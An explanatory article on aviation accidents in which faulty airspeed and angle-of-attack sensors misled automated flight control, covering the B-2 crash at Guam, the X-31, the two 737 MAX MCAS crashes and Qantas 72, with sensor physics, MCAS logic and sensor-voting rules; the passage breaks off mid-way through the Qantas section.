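# Aviation accidents in which faulty sensors misled automated flight control

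## Flight sensors and the automation that relies on them

Aircraft automation steers an aircraft or sets its engine thrust without a pilot moving the controls. On some aircraft, it also limits the maneuvers pilots can make. It relies on sensor measurements, chiefly of airspeed and the angle at which air meets the wing. These measurements are nearly always accurate, but in a small group of accidents they were false. In those accidents, the automation mostly worked as designed, and it either flew the aircraft into danger or abruptly left a surprised crew to fly it.

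A US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed on take-off at Guam on 23 February 2008 because its flight control computers were using faulty air pressure data. Moisture had got into three of the aircraft's 24 air pressure sensors, and technicians recalibrated the sensors after an error message appeared before the flight. *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety briefing on the crash (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), explains that this set the three wet sensors to read correctly while wet. The crew then switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required, which dried the sensors and made their readings wrong. On the runway, the cockpit showed an airspeed 12 knots too high. Just after lift-off, the flight control computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the air were striking the wing from above, and pitched the nose up about 30 degrees. The bomber climbed some 80 feet, lost lift and rolled until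 its left wingtip hit the ground. Both pilots ejected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident board's president told reporters that the board saw no inherent flaw in the B-2's design or flight controls.

### Angle of attack and stall

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack because the air comes at it from below. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical value, often around 15 degrees at low speed. Past that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and lift drops. This is a stall, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

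A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French accident investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, gives figures for the Airbus A330. One extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots near the ground and about 25 knots in cruise. At a typical cruising speed, the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off its stall warning, so a sensor that reads two degrees too high could trigger a false warning.

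Most airliners measure angle of attack with a small vane that lines up with the airflow like a weathervane. The Boeing 737 has two, one on each side of the nose. According to AviationPros, other aircraft use a rotating probe with one slot above its centreline and one below, which turns until the pressure at the two slots is equal. The B-2 calculates the angle from pressures at its 24 sensors. The board president told the Guam broadcaster KUAM that 12 are on top of the aircraft and 12 are underneath.

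Vanes stick out into the airstream, and in 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned operators that ordinary operations can damage them, the Flight Safety Foundation (2019) reported. A bird strike can turn a vane to a very high reading and cut off its anti-ice current, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). A constant offset is harder to notice because the reading still changes as the aircraft moves. The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had received a replacement sensor the day before with an undetected bias of 21 degrees, Good Morning America reported. An error of that size is larger than the whole range of angles between level flight and a stall.

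A faulty angle-of-attack vane on the 737 can also cause errors in the displayed airspeed and altitude. Air pressure at the side of the fuselage varies with the angle of attack, so the plane's computers use the angle to correct their pressure readings.

### Airspeed

An aircraft gets its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, catches the oncoming air and measures the total pressure, p_t. Small holes at right angles to the flow measure the static pressure, p_s, which is the pressure of the surrounding air. NASA's *Pitot*, an educational page on the instrument, derives the relation from Bernoulli's equation for a steady flow, where ρ is the density of the air and V its speed:

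p_s + ½ρV² = p_t, and therefore V = √(2(p_t − p_s)/ρ)

At sea level, an airspeed of 70 metres per second (about 136 knots, roughly an airliner's landing speed) produces a pressure difference of about 3,000 pascals, or three per cent of atmospheric pressure. At 7 metres per second the difference is only 30 pascals, so pitot probes are of little use at very low speeds. Because the computed speed is proportional to the square root of the pressure difference, a blockage that removes three quarters of the difference halves the computed speed.

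What a blocked probe does to the reading depends on where the blockage is. FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for pilots, goes through the cases:

- If the front opening of the tube clogs but its drain hole stays open, the pressure inside falls to that of the surrounding air and the indicated speed drops to zero.
- If the opening and the drain both clog, the tube traps the old pressure. The indicated speed then rises when the aircraft climbs and falls when it descends, whatever the real speed is doing.
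- If the static holes clog, the altimeter freezes. The airspeed reads too low above the altitude of the blockage and too high below it.

Aircraft usually carry heaters to protect against ice, but the X-31, an experimental jet that NASA flew with US and German partners, had an unheated probe on its nose. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that researchers thought heating was unnecessary because they were flying in the desert. NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator* recounts that on 19 January 1995 ice formed in or around the probe, the flight control computer received bad data and the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected.

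Above about 30,000 feet, even a heated probe can take in ice crystals faster than its heater melts them. The crystals bounce off the outside without leaving visible ice, but they pile up inside the tube. According to the BEA, the blockage usually lasts one or two minutes, after which the reading recovers by itself.

Airliners cruise too fast for the simple formula, since air compresses noticeably as it comes to rest in the tube. Their computers first use the two pressures to find the Mach number, which is the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, and derive other quantities from that. One false pressure thus produces a whole set of false values. BEA works through the case of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose computed Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because of ice:

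| Quantity | True value | Value computed from the iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed (the pressure-based speed that pilots fly by) | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed (the actual speed through the air) | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The false airspeed also makes the calculated wind wrong. The aircraft's motion sensors do not depend on the pitot probe, so they still give the correct ground speed of 431 knots. The computer subtracts the false airspeed of 182 knots and treats the remaining 249 knots as a tailwind.

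### Height above the ground and weight on wheels

An ordinary altimeter is a barometer that gives height above a chosen pressure level, and the crew must adjust it for the day's weather. By the FAA handbook's rule of thumb, an error of a quarter of an inch of mercury in that setting puts the reading off by about 250 feet. The B-2's altimeter was 136 feet off while the aircraft was still on the ground, but the runway had no sign giving the field's elevation, so the crew had nothing to compare the reading with.

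A barometer also doesn't account for terrain, so aircraft measure their height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which transmits a signal downwards and calculates the distance from the echo's delay. Automatic landing systems and ground-proximity warnings depend on it. If some of the signal leaks directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one, the delay is very short, and the altimeter computes a height close to zero while the aircraft is still high above the ground.

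Weight-on-wheels sensors are switches or proximity detectors on the landing gear that respond when the aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers. Computers use them to determine whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground. Thrust reversers and the panels that reduce the wing's lift after touchdown would be dangerous in flight, so the control logic keeps them locked until the gear compresses. A switch can stick, or a mechanic can set it incorrectly. Even when the sensor works correctly, a very gentle landing can compress the gear too little to trip the switch, and the computers then treat the aircraft as still flying.

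### From probe to control surface

On the A330, three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors feed small converters that turn pressure into electrical signals. The signals go to three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which also contain motion sensors. The ADIRUs compute airspeed, Mach number and altitude, and pass on angle of attack. One uses the captain's probes, another the first officer's and the third a standby set, so each chain runs separately. Three primary and two secondary flight control computers compare the results by voting rules, combine them with the pilots' commands and send position orders to the control surfaces.

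The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to the computers and has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. The control law is the rule that turns stick movement and sensor data into surface movement, and it can change when the computers lose data. The airspeed the computers use also goes to the engine management system, the flaps and the ground-proximity warning, among other systems.

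The 737 is a hybrid in which pilots move the main control surfaces through cables and computers mostly act alongside them. James Albright, a pilot and former Air Force safety chief who has criticized Boeing, the FAA and the Lion Air crew, calls the 737 MAX's flight control computer "little more than a digital autopilot".

An error can enter anywhere on this route, even after a sensor has measured correctly. On Qantas flight 72, an A330 that twice pitched down without warning off Western Australia in October 2008, the fault was in the processor of one air data unit. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled altitude data as angle of attack, and the unit sent this data on as valid. They never established what triggered the fault.

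### How much the automation can do, and whether a pilot can stop it

An autopilot steers towards targets that the crew has chosen, such as a heading or an altitude. The crew can disconnect it at any time. It also disconnects itself when its data fail its checks. The A330's autopilot, for example, needs at least two air data sources that pass its computers' checks. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine thrust to meet a target. Pilots can take over by moving the thrust levers or pressing a button on them. When the A330's autothrust disconnects because of bad data, the engines stay at their last setting until somebody moves the levers, and a chime sounds every five seconds as a reminder.

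Stability functions, such as the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), work in the background while the pilot flies by hand. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a speed trim system that improves the aircraft's pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. MCAS brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser has a strong effect on pitch, and the original MCAS could move it repeatedly. Pilots could counter each movement with the trim switches or cut power to the trim motor, so they formally kept final control. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, as Albright notes, so crews had to recognise the effects of a system they had never heard of.

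Envelope protection has the most authority. In the A330's normal control law, the computers limit pitch, bank, speed, structural load and angle of attack, and the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This is valuable because pilots do sometimes pull back in a stall. But when the angle-of-attack data are false, the computers can override a pilot's correct inputs. On Qantas 72, the computers dropped the nose by 8.5 degrees, and the captain's full backward pull had no effect for almost two seconds. The protection disappears only when the control law changes, as it did on Air France 447 after the computers rejected their airspeed data.

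An override also helps little if the pilot has no reason to use it. According to a NASA safety presentation, the X-31's pilot could have switched to a backup control mode at any time before he lost control. The presentation lists reliance on the system's own warning lights among the things that went wrong.

### Correct relative to its inputs

A flight computer is correct relative to its inputs if it gives the command its specification requires for the values it receives, whatever the true state of the aircraft. The B-2's computer received a negative angle of attack and gave the strong nose-up command specified for that value. This would have suited an aircraft that really had a negative angle of attack, but the B-2 was taking off normally, and the command destroyed it.

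In a coding error, the program outputs something other than f(y), the specified response to the sensor reading y, and would do so even with a perfect sensor. In a faulty specification, the program correctly outputs f(y), but f either gives a dangerous response to a true reading or doesn't account for false readings that the designers should have expected. Much of the argument over these accidents is about what the designers should have expected, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

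Each component has to be judged separately on whether it worked as designed. When ice blocks a probe, an air data unit that computes 97 knots has calculated correctly from the pressure in the tube. The unit on Qantas 72 did not work as designed, because it mislabelled its own data. The flight control computers that received the data did, but their filtering algorithm could not handle false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. According to Flight Safety Australia, this gap in the specification had led to a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

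The 737 MAX is an easier case to judge. A 2020 FAA summary, quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document, listed the design issues that Boeing had to correct, and the first was that MCAS used a single angle-of-attack sensor. This was a problem with the specification, so even flawless code would not have fixed it.

The B-2 case is less clear than the board president made it sound, because whether the design was sound depends on whether calibration counts as part of it. The flight control computers passed the test, but the calibration routine had accepted a correction for three sensors that disagreed with 21 others. O'Connor and Lloyd recommend that calibration reproduce the conditions of actual use and that crews check the result against something outside the system. In this case, the airfield's elevation would have worked. The Air Force, in the news release reprinted as SpaceWar's *B-2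 Accident Report Released* (2008), also cited poor communication. Some technicians knew to dry the sensors with the heaters before calibrating, but that advice had never reached the rest.

According to NASA, simulations before the X-31 accident had shown that a failure of the aircraft's pressure-sensing system would be catastrophic, but no corrective action followed.

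## The 737 MAX: a flight control function driven by one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. On both aircraft, the angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the nose read far too high, and in response the flight control function MCAS repeatedly tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The sensor on the right side kept working, but MCAS did not use it.

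### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger, more powerful engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In the summary of its MAX review, the FAA (2020) explains that this makes the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as an approach to a stall or a tight turn at high speed. US rules require that pilots have to pull harder in those situations.

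Airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but Boeing still had to meet the rule, and it wanted the MAX to feel like the NG. It solved the problem in software. MCAS pushes the nose down at high angles of attack, so a pilot who wants to keep raising it has to pull harder. When the angle falls again, MCAS puts the stabiliser back. The FAA found that the MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS or a comparable function, so Boeing later corrected MCAS rather than removing it.

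MCAS was meant to make a small correction to the feel of the pilot's column, but it did so by moving the stabiliser. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser moves far enough out of position, the elevators alone cannot hold the nose up.

### The original logic

Trimming an aircraft means setting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the column. On the 737, pilots do this with switches on the control wheel. The switches run an electric motor, which MCAS also runs.

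The MAX has two flight control computers, and only one of them runs MCAS on any given flight. After the aircraft powers up it is the left one, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. Each computer gets its angle of attack from the air data unit on its own side, which reads the vane on that side. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of Lion Air 610, describes the function as Boeing first delivered it. Simplified, and with the FAA's figures for speed and size, it worked like this:

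```
alpha = angle of attack from the sensor on this computer's side
armed = airborne AND autopilot off AND flaps fully up
ready = true

repeat throughout the flight:

    if armed and ready and alpha > threshold(Mach):
        amount = table(alpha, Mach)       # at most 2.5 degrees
        move stabiliser nose-down by amount, at 0.27 degrees per second
        ready = false

    if a pilot presses an electric trim switch:
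        stop the MCAS movement and obey the switch
        after release, wait 5 seconds
        ready = true                      # fires again if alpha is still high

    if not ready and alpha < reset_threshold:
        move stabiliser back to where it started
        ready = true
```

At 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds. The cockpit trim scale runs from 0 to 17 units, each equal to one degree. Four units is neutral, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. On Ethiopian 302, the first activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5 degrees the software allowed.

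When the angle-of-attack reading is correct, lowering the nose brings it below the threshold, and MCAS then reverses its stabiliser movement. A reading that is much too high stays above the threshold even after the nose comes down. In that case, MCAS moves the stabiliser once and stops, unless the pilot uses the trim switches. If the pilot presses a switch, even briefly, MCAS resets on release and moves the stabiliser again five seconds later. According to KNKT, this design was based on the assumption that pilots would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim. A pilot who pressed it only briefly reversed a fraction of the movement before MCAS made another full one.

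The software also did not account for the stabiliser's current position. Each command moved the stabiliser further from where it already was, so the movements added up. From a typical take-off setting of 5.6 units, three full commands with no correction between them would move it to its nose-down limit. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches move the stabiliser at the slower of its two speeds, while MCAS used the faster one.

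On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim. MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing modified the circuit to disable this safeguard while MCAS was active. A pilot who pulled back when the nose dropped therefore did not stop the trim.

The trim switches overrode MCAS only while a pilot held them. Either of the two cut-out switches beside the thrust levers stopped MCAS for good, but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

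### A sensor 21 degrees out

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old when a different sensor began causing problems. From 26 October 2018 the captain's display repeatedly showed warning flags instead of speed and altitude readings. Engineers in the Indonesian cities of Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the fault messages, but the flags came back. One engineer in Manado skipped a wiring check because of rain and the danger of lightning. The pilots asked for more to be done, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor.

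Laboratory tests later found an intermittent break in the wiring of the old sensor, which worked properly only above about 60 °C. When the aircraft's computers detect this kind of electrical fault, they stop using the sensor's data. The replacement sensor had no electrical fault, but it read about 21 degrees too high. The air data unit labelled this reading valid, and the computers could not detect the error.

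The replacement sensor was removed from a Malaysian 737 in August 2017 after similar warning flags. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, replaced its eroded vane, calibrated it and approved it for service that November. The FAA's summary attributes the error to a miscalibration during an earlier repair, which the shop's tests did not catch.

The installation test in Denpasar could also have revealed the miscalibration. The recommended test uses a fixture that holds the vane at known angles, but Denpasar did not have one. The permitted alternative was to push the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and to check the value on the stall-warning computer each time. The engineer did not write down the values. The engineer gave investigators photographs, but one photograph of the captain's display showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and those of the stall-warning computer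 were taken in another aircraft. KNKT could not establish that anyone had performed the test properly. The procedure seems to have been adequate, since the FAA reports that the investigation confirmed the test would reveal a miscalibrated sensor.

### The flight from Denpasar

The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening with the new sensor. Throughout the flight, the left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by about 21 degrees, and the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, kept running. The false angle also made the speed and altitude on the captain's side read too low.

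After the flaps came up, the first officer engaged the autopilot for about a minute. When it disengaged, MCAS began to trim the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up, over and over. At about 5,000 feet, while the crew were trying to re-engage the autopilot, the aircraft descended and sped up, and the control column became harder to move.

Near 10,000 feet the crew used the cut-out switches, and the movements stopped. At about 17,000 feet they restored the power, MCAS started again, and they cut it off a second time. They then trimmed by hand for more than an hour until they landed. Restoring the power after the switches had worked suggests that they did not know what was causing the movements, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

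The crew reported in the aircraft's log that the speeds and altitudes disagreed and that a warning light for the "feel" system had come on. This system changes the force on the column at high angles of attack, so the false reading had set it off as well. The crew did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. An engineer in Jakarta worked from the symptoms in the log, flushed the left-hand pressure modules and cleaned an electrical connector. Both systems passed their tests, and the engineer released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning with the faulty sensor still in place.

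For a disagreement between the two airspeeds, the troubleshooting guide listed six repairs in order of likelihood, and replacing the angle-of-attack sensor came fifth. The guide contained no instruction for engineers to measure the sensor's output.

### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta shortly after 6:20 local time with 189 people on board. The captain had flown about 6,000 hours and the first officer about 5,200. The captain had the flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the problems in the log.

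The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within a minute the displays showed a disagreement between the two airspeed readings, then between the two altitude readings. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the plane's altitude. He told the controller they had a flight control problem, and the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed.

MCAS first activated when the flaps were fully up, about two minutes after take-off. It moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed back up and called for the flaps to be partly extended, which disarmed MCAS. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that either pilot linked the flaps to the automatic trim. About two and a half minutes later the flaps came up again, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS was armed for the rest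 of the flight.

For the next five minutes the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet by trimming up after almost every activation, usually for several seconds. This kept the stabiliser above 5 units most of the time. Meanwhile the first officer took some time to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud. The checklist did not address the moving stabiliser. Controllers, who knew only that the flight had some control problem, gave the crew seven heading changes in about five minutes.

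The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The published transcript contains no warning from him about how much trim the aircraft had been needing. The first officer took control at 6:30:54, and the recording ended exactly one minute later. In that minute his presses on the switch were much too short to keep up:

| MCAS activation | Stabiliser afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabiliser afterwards |
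|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00, for 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 6:31:15, for 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 units |
| 6:31:27, for 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 6:31:43, for 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | not stated |

As the stabiliser moved, the first officer pulled harder, with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control about keeping other aircraft clear, answered that it was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Java Sea, killing everyone on board. After the final flap retraction, the flight data recorder had logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots.

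### The alert that most aircraft lacked

The 737 has a cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, for this kind of sensor fault. It appears when the left and right angle-of-attack readings differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds in flight. Lion Air 610 met these conditions, with a difference of 21 degrees, but the message did not appear.

Boeing had introduced the alert on the NG in 2006 and meant it to be standard on the MAX, but the display software it received tied the alert to an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The alert therefore worked only for the airlines that had bought the gauge, about 20 per cent of the total, and Lion Air was not one of them. According to KNKT, Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct the error in a software update in 2020. After the Lion Air crash,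 a Boeing review board reached the same conclusion about safety, but the company brought the update forward.

Boeing's reasoning is somewhat persuasive as it applies to the pilots. The procedure for AOA DISAGREE only warned them that airspeed and altitude might be wrong, and it listed no action to take. Other messages on Lion Air 610 already gave the same warning. The alert also would not have mentioned the stabiliser.

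The alert probably mattered much more for maintenance. The crew from Denpasar never saw the message, so they could not report it. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for AOA DISAGREE would have fixed the problem the crew did report. If the message had been in the log, the Jakarta engineer would have had reason, hours before flight 610, to examine the sensor his colleague had just installed.

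### What the Indonesian investigators found at fault

In the synopsis of its report, KNKT describes failures in maintenance, crew actions and design:

- The installation test in Denpasar did not detect the 21-degree error in the replacement sensor.
- The crew of the previous flight did not report the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches.
- The aircraft had no working AOA DISAGREE alert.
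- The crew of flight 610 began a checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but did not identify a runaway stabiliser, the standard name for a stabiliser that moves without a command from the pilots.
- The many alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the calls from air traffic control made the aircraft harder for them to control.
- The design and certification of MCAS were inadequate.
- The flight manual and the crews' training contained no information about MCAS.

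The investigators also reviewed the pilots' training records. The captain had passed all his checks, but an instructor had written in 2017 that his cockpit teamwork needed to improve. The first officer's instructors had noted that he had trouble flying by hand and recovering from stalls. These weaknesses may help to explain the last minute of the flight. But they mattered only because the sensor was wrong and the software acted on its readings, and an airline has to expect that some of its pilots will be weaker than others. KNKT made recommendations to seven organisations, including Lion Air, Xtra Aerospace, Boeing and the FAA.

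### From one accident to the next

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a nose-down stabiliser movement caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots were to treat it as a runaway stabiliser and use the cut-out switches. The agency also told Boeing to address the software but let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

The flight from Denpasar was a large part of the reason, because the FAA took it as an indication that an average crew with no prior knowledge could sort out the failure using existing procedures. This was weak evidence, since only one of the two crews that had met the fault by then had survived it. The surviving crew had also needed a large part of the climb to find the switches, and had then turned MCAS back on. Ethiopian Airlines put the new instructions in its manual on 11 November.

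### Ethiopian 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The captain, aged 29, had flown about 8,100 hours, and the first officer, aged 25, had flown 361. The two angle-of-attack readings were normal during the take-off run. Just after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, with the last part of the rise taking three quarters of a second, while the right reading peaked at 15.3 degrees. An anti-ice warning followed a few seconds later. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the left sensor, but the Ethiopian investigators' final report did not include the evidence for this.

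The stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude displayed on the captain's side dropped below the true values. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. This prevented MCAS from activating, but the autopilot relied on the same sensor. A computer used the false angle of attack to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. After 32 seconds, with the aircraft descending at 1,400 feet per minute, the autopilot disconnected.

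The crew had already begun to retract the flaps, so MCAS took over almost at once. The four activations went as follows:

1. At 8:40:00 local time MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force and then trimmed up, but only for two seconds, which brought the stabiliser to 2.3 units.
2. Five seconds later MCAS started again and reached 0.4 units before the captain interrupted it. He held the switch for nine seconds this time and got back to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested the cut-out switches, the captain agreed, and they used them at about 8:40:38.
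3. At 8:40:43 MCAS sent another nose-down command. The motor had no power, and the stabiliser did not move.
4. At about 8:43:20, after the crew had restored the power, MCAS trimmed nose-down for five seconds, from 2.3 to 1.0 units.

Less than forty seconds after the first activation, the crew used the switches that the FAA's directive called for. But by then the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, less than half its take-off setting of 5.6, and it would stay there until they moved it by hand. The aircraft still gained several thousand feet, but both pilots had to pull on their columns together to make it climb, and the nose fell whenever one of them stopped.

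They were also flying far too fast. The engines had stayed at about 94 per cent of their maximum fan speed, close to full climb power, since take-off. This was partly because the bad sensor had made the left and right airspeeds disagree. When the flight management computer detected the disagreement, it stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The only sign of this was a mode label that did not change when it should have. Neither pilot pulled the thrust levers back. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots at the cut-out, passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots about forty seconds later, and then settled at between 360 and 375 knots.

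### Why they could not trim by hand

According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), the captain asked at 8:41:46 whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and asked whether he could try it manually. Eight seconds later he said manual trim was not working either.

The trim wheel moves the stabiliser against the pressure of the air, which grows with the square of the airspeed. At 370 knots, the pressure was nearly twice what it had been at the first activation, when the aircraft was flying at 267 knots. The pilots' pull on the column deflected the elevators upwards, which put an additional load on the stabiliser that the person turning the wheel had to overcome. Easing off the column would have lightened the load, but with the stabiliser so far out of trim the nose would have dropped. The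 FAA later had Boeing analyse and test the forces on the wheel, and accepted that they met the rules up to the maximum operating speed, but Flight 302 was flying faster than that.

France's BEA, which took part in the investigation, put more weight on the crew's actions. According to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), it said the captain's failure to reduce thrust and his insufficient use of electric trim after the MCAS commands together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. It also noted that the crew had carried out only one step of the stall procedure, lowering the nose, and had left the autothrottle on.

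The recorded data support this account of how the forces grew. If the captain of flight 302 had held the electric trim switch until the column felt light, and only then cut the power, the crew could have flown on with little need for the trim wheel. The flight from Denpasar shows that trimming by hand could work for over an hour. The trim switches and the cut-out were both correct remedies, but cutting the power before the column felt light left the crew dependent on the wheel. The captain was also dealing with a shaking column, false speed readings and warnings that he was about to hit the ground.

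At 8:42:54 both pilots said "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor. Identifying it did not help them move the stabiliser. At 8:43:11 two short presses on the electric trim moved the stabiliser 0.2 units nose-up, which means that the motor had power again. The pilots had no other means of trimming, but restoring power also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser. Its last activation then moved the stabiliser 1.3 units nose-down.

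Within seconds the nose was nearly 8 degrees below the horizon, and the pilots could not raise it even by pulling with up to 110 pounds of force. The aircraft reached 500 knots and a 40-degree dive before it struck a field 28 nautical miles from the airport. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and wreckage from the site pointed to a link with Lion Air 610.

### Two readings on board, one in use

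The flight recorders stored both angles of attack on both flights:

| Flight and moment | Left sensor | Right sensor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, 15 seconds after the first MCAS activation began | 18° | −3° | 21° |
| Ethiopian 302, just after lift-off | 74.5° | 15.3° | 59° |

The Lion Air values come from a moment when the aircraft was descending at about 3,200 feet per minute. A computer connected to the right sensor would have received an angle of minus 3 degrees and would not have pushed the nose down. Because the active computer alternates between flights, an aircraft with the same fault could have had repeated MCAS activations on one flight and none on the next.

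There was also time to notice that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. On Lion Air 610, the readings already differed at 80 knots on the runway, more than two minutes before MCAS activated. On Ethiopian 302, they had been far apart for 76 seconds.

Other computers on the aircraft compared data from the left and right sides. On Lion Air 610, the display computers received data from both air data units and displayed messages that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. On Ethiopian 302, the flight management computer rejected the conflicting speeds. The AOA DISAGREE alert, where it worked, compared the two angle-of-attack readings. MCAS had more power over the aircraft's pitch than any of these systems, but its input had no such check.

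With only two sensors, a computer cannot tell which one is wrong, as it might with a third. This hardly mattered for MCAS, because the aircraft flies safely without it in ordinary conditions, so it can be switched off whenever the sensors disagree. Boeing's corrected software switches MCAS off when the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The difference on Lion Air 610 was almost four times that limit, and on Ethiopian 302 it was never less than about 49 degrees before the final dive.

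## Qantas 72: one faulty unit among three

The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each with its own air data unit, so its flight control computers can usually tell which reading is wrong. On 7 October 2008, one faulty unit made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people, although the other two units worked normally for the whole flight.

### Four ways to combine readings

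A voting rule is any rule for comparing redundant readings and settling on one value. For example, three sensors might read 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees when the true angle is a little over 2 degrees.

- **Comparison of two.** A computer that receives only 2.1 and 50.6 can tell that they disagree but not which is right, as with Boeing's corrected MCAS.
- **Average.** (2.1 + 2.3 + 50.6) / 3 = 18.3 degrees. No sensor measured this angle, and it is large enough to indicate a stall.
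- **Median.** The middle value is 2.3 degrees. If the wild reading were 90 instead of 50.6, the median would still be 2.3. If it were −40, the median would be 2.1.
- **Majority.** The computer keeps the readings that agree within a set tolerance, here 2.1 and 2.3, and discards the other. A tight tolerance throws out good sensors, and a loose one lets errors through.

The average moves by a third of a degree for every degree of error in one sensor, without limit. The median is bounded. If a and b are the good readings, with a ≤ b, and x is any third reading, then

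median(a, b, x) = min(max(a, x), b)

which always lies between a and b. This guarantee holds only while no more than one reading is wrong.

### Why the A330 averaged two sensors

The A330's computers used the median for most of their data, but not for angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident, attributes the exception to the sensors' positions. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount. The median is then one of the wrong readings, and the computers may reject sensor 1 even though it is the most accurate.

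This happened on an A340 test flight in December 1991. The A340 shares its flight control design with the A330, and Airbus had started with the rule from its smaller A320. After the test flight Airbus rewrote the rule to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, with sensor 3 as a check. An average of two has no protection against a wild value, so the new rule needed other safeguards. As the ATSB describes it, it worked like this:

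1. The computers compare the three readings 25 times a second. If one differs from the median by more than a threshold for over a second without a break, they reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation they use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this value can change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, they ignore both current readings and use the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
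4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, they take the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, with no limit on the change and no comparison with the median. Then they go back to normal operation.

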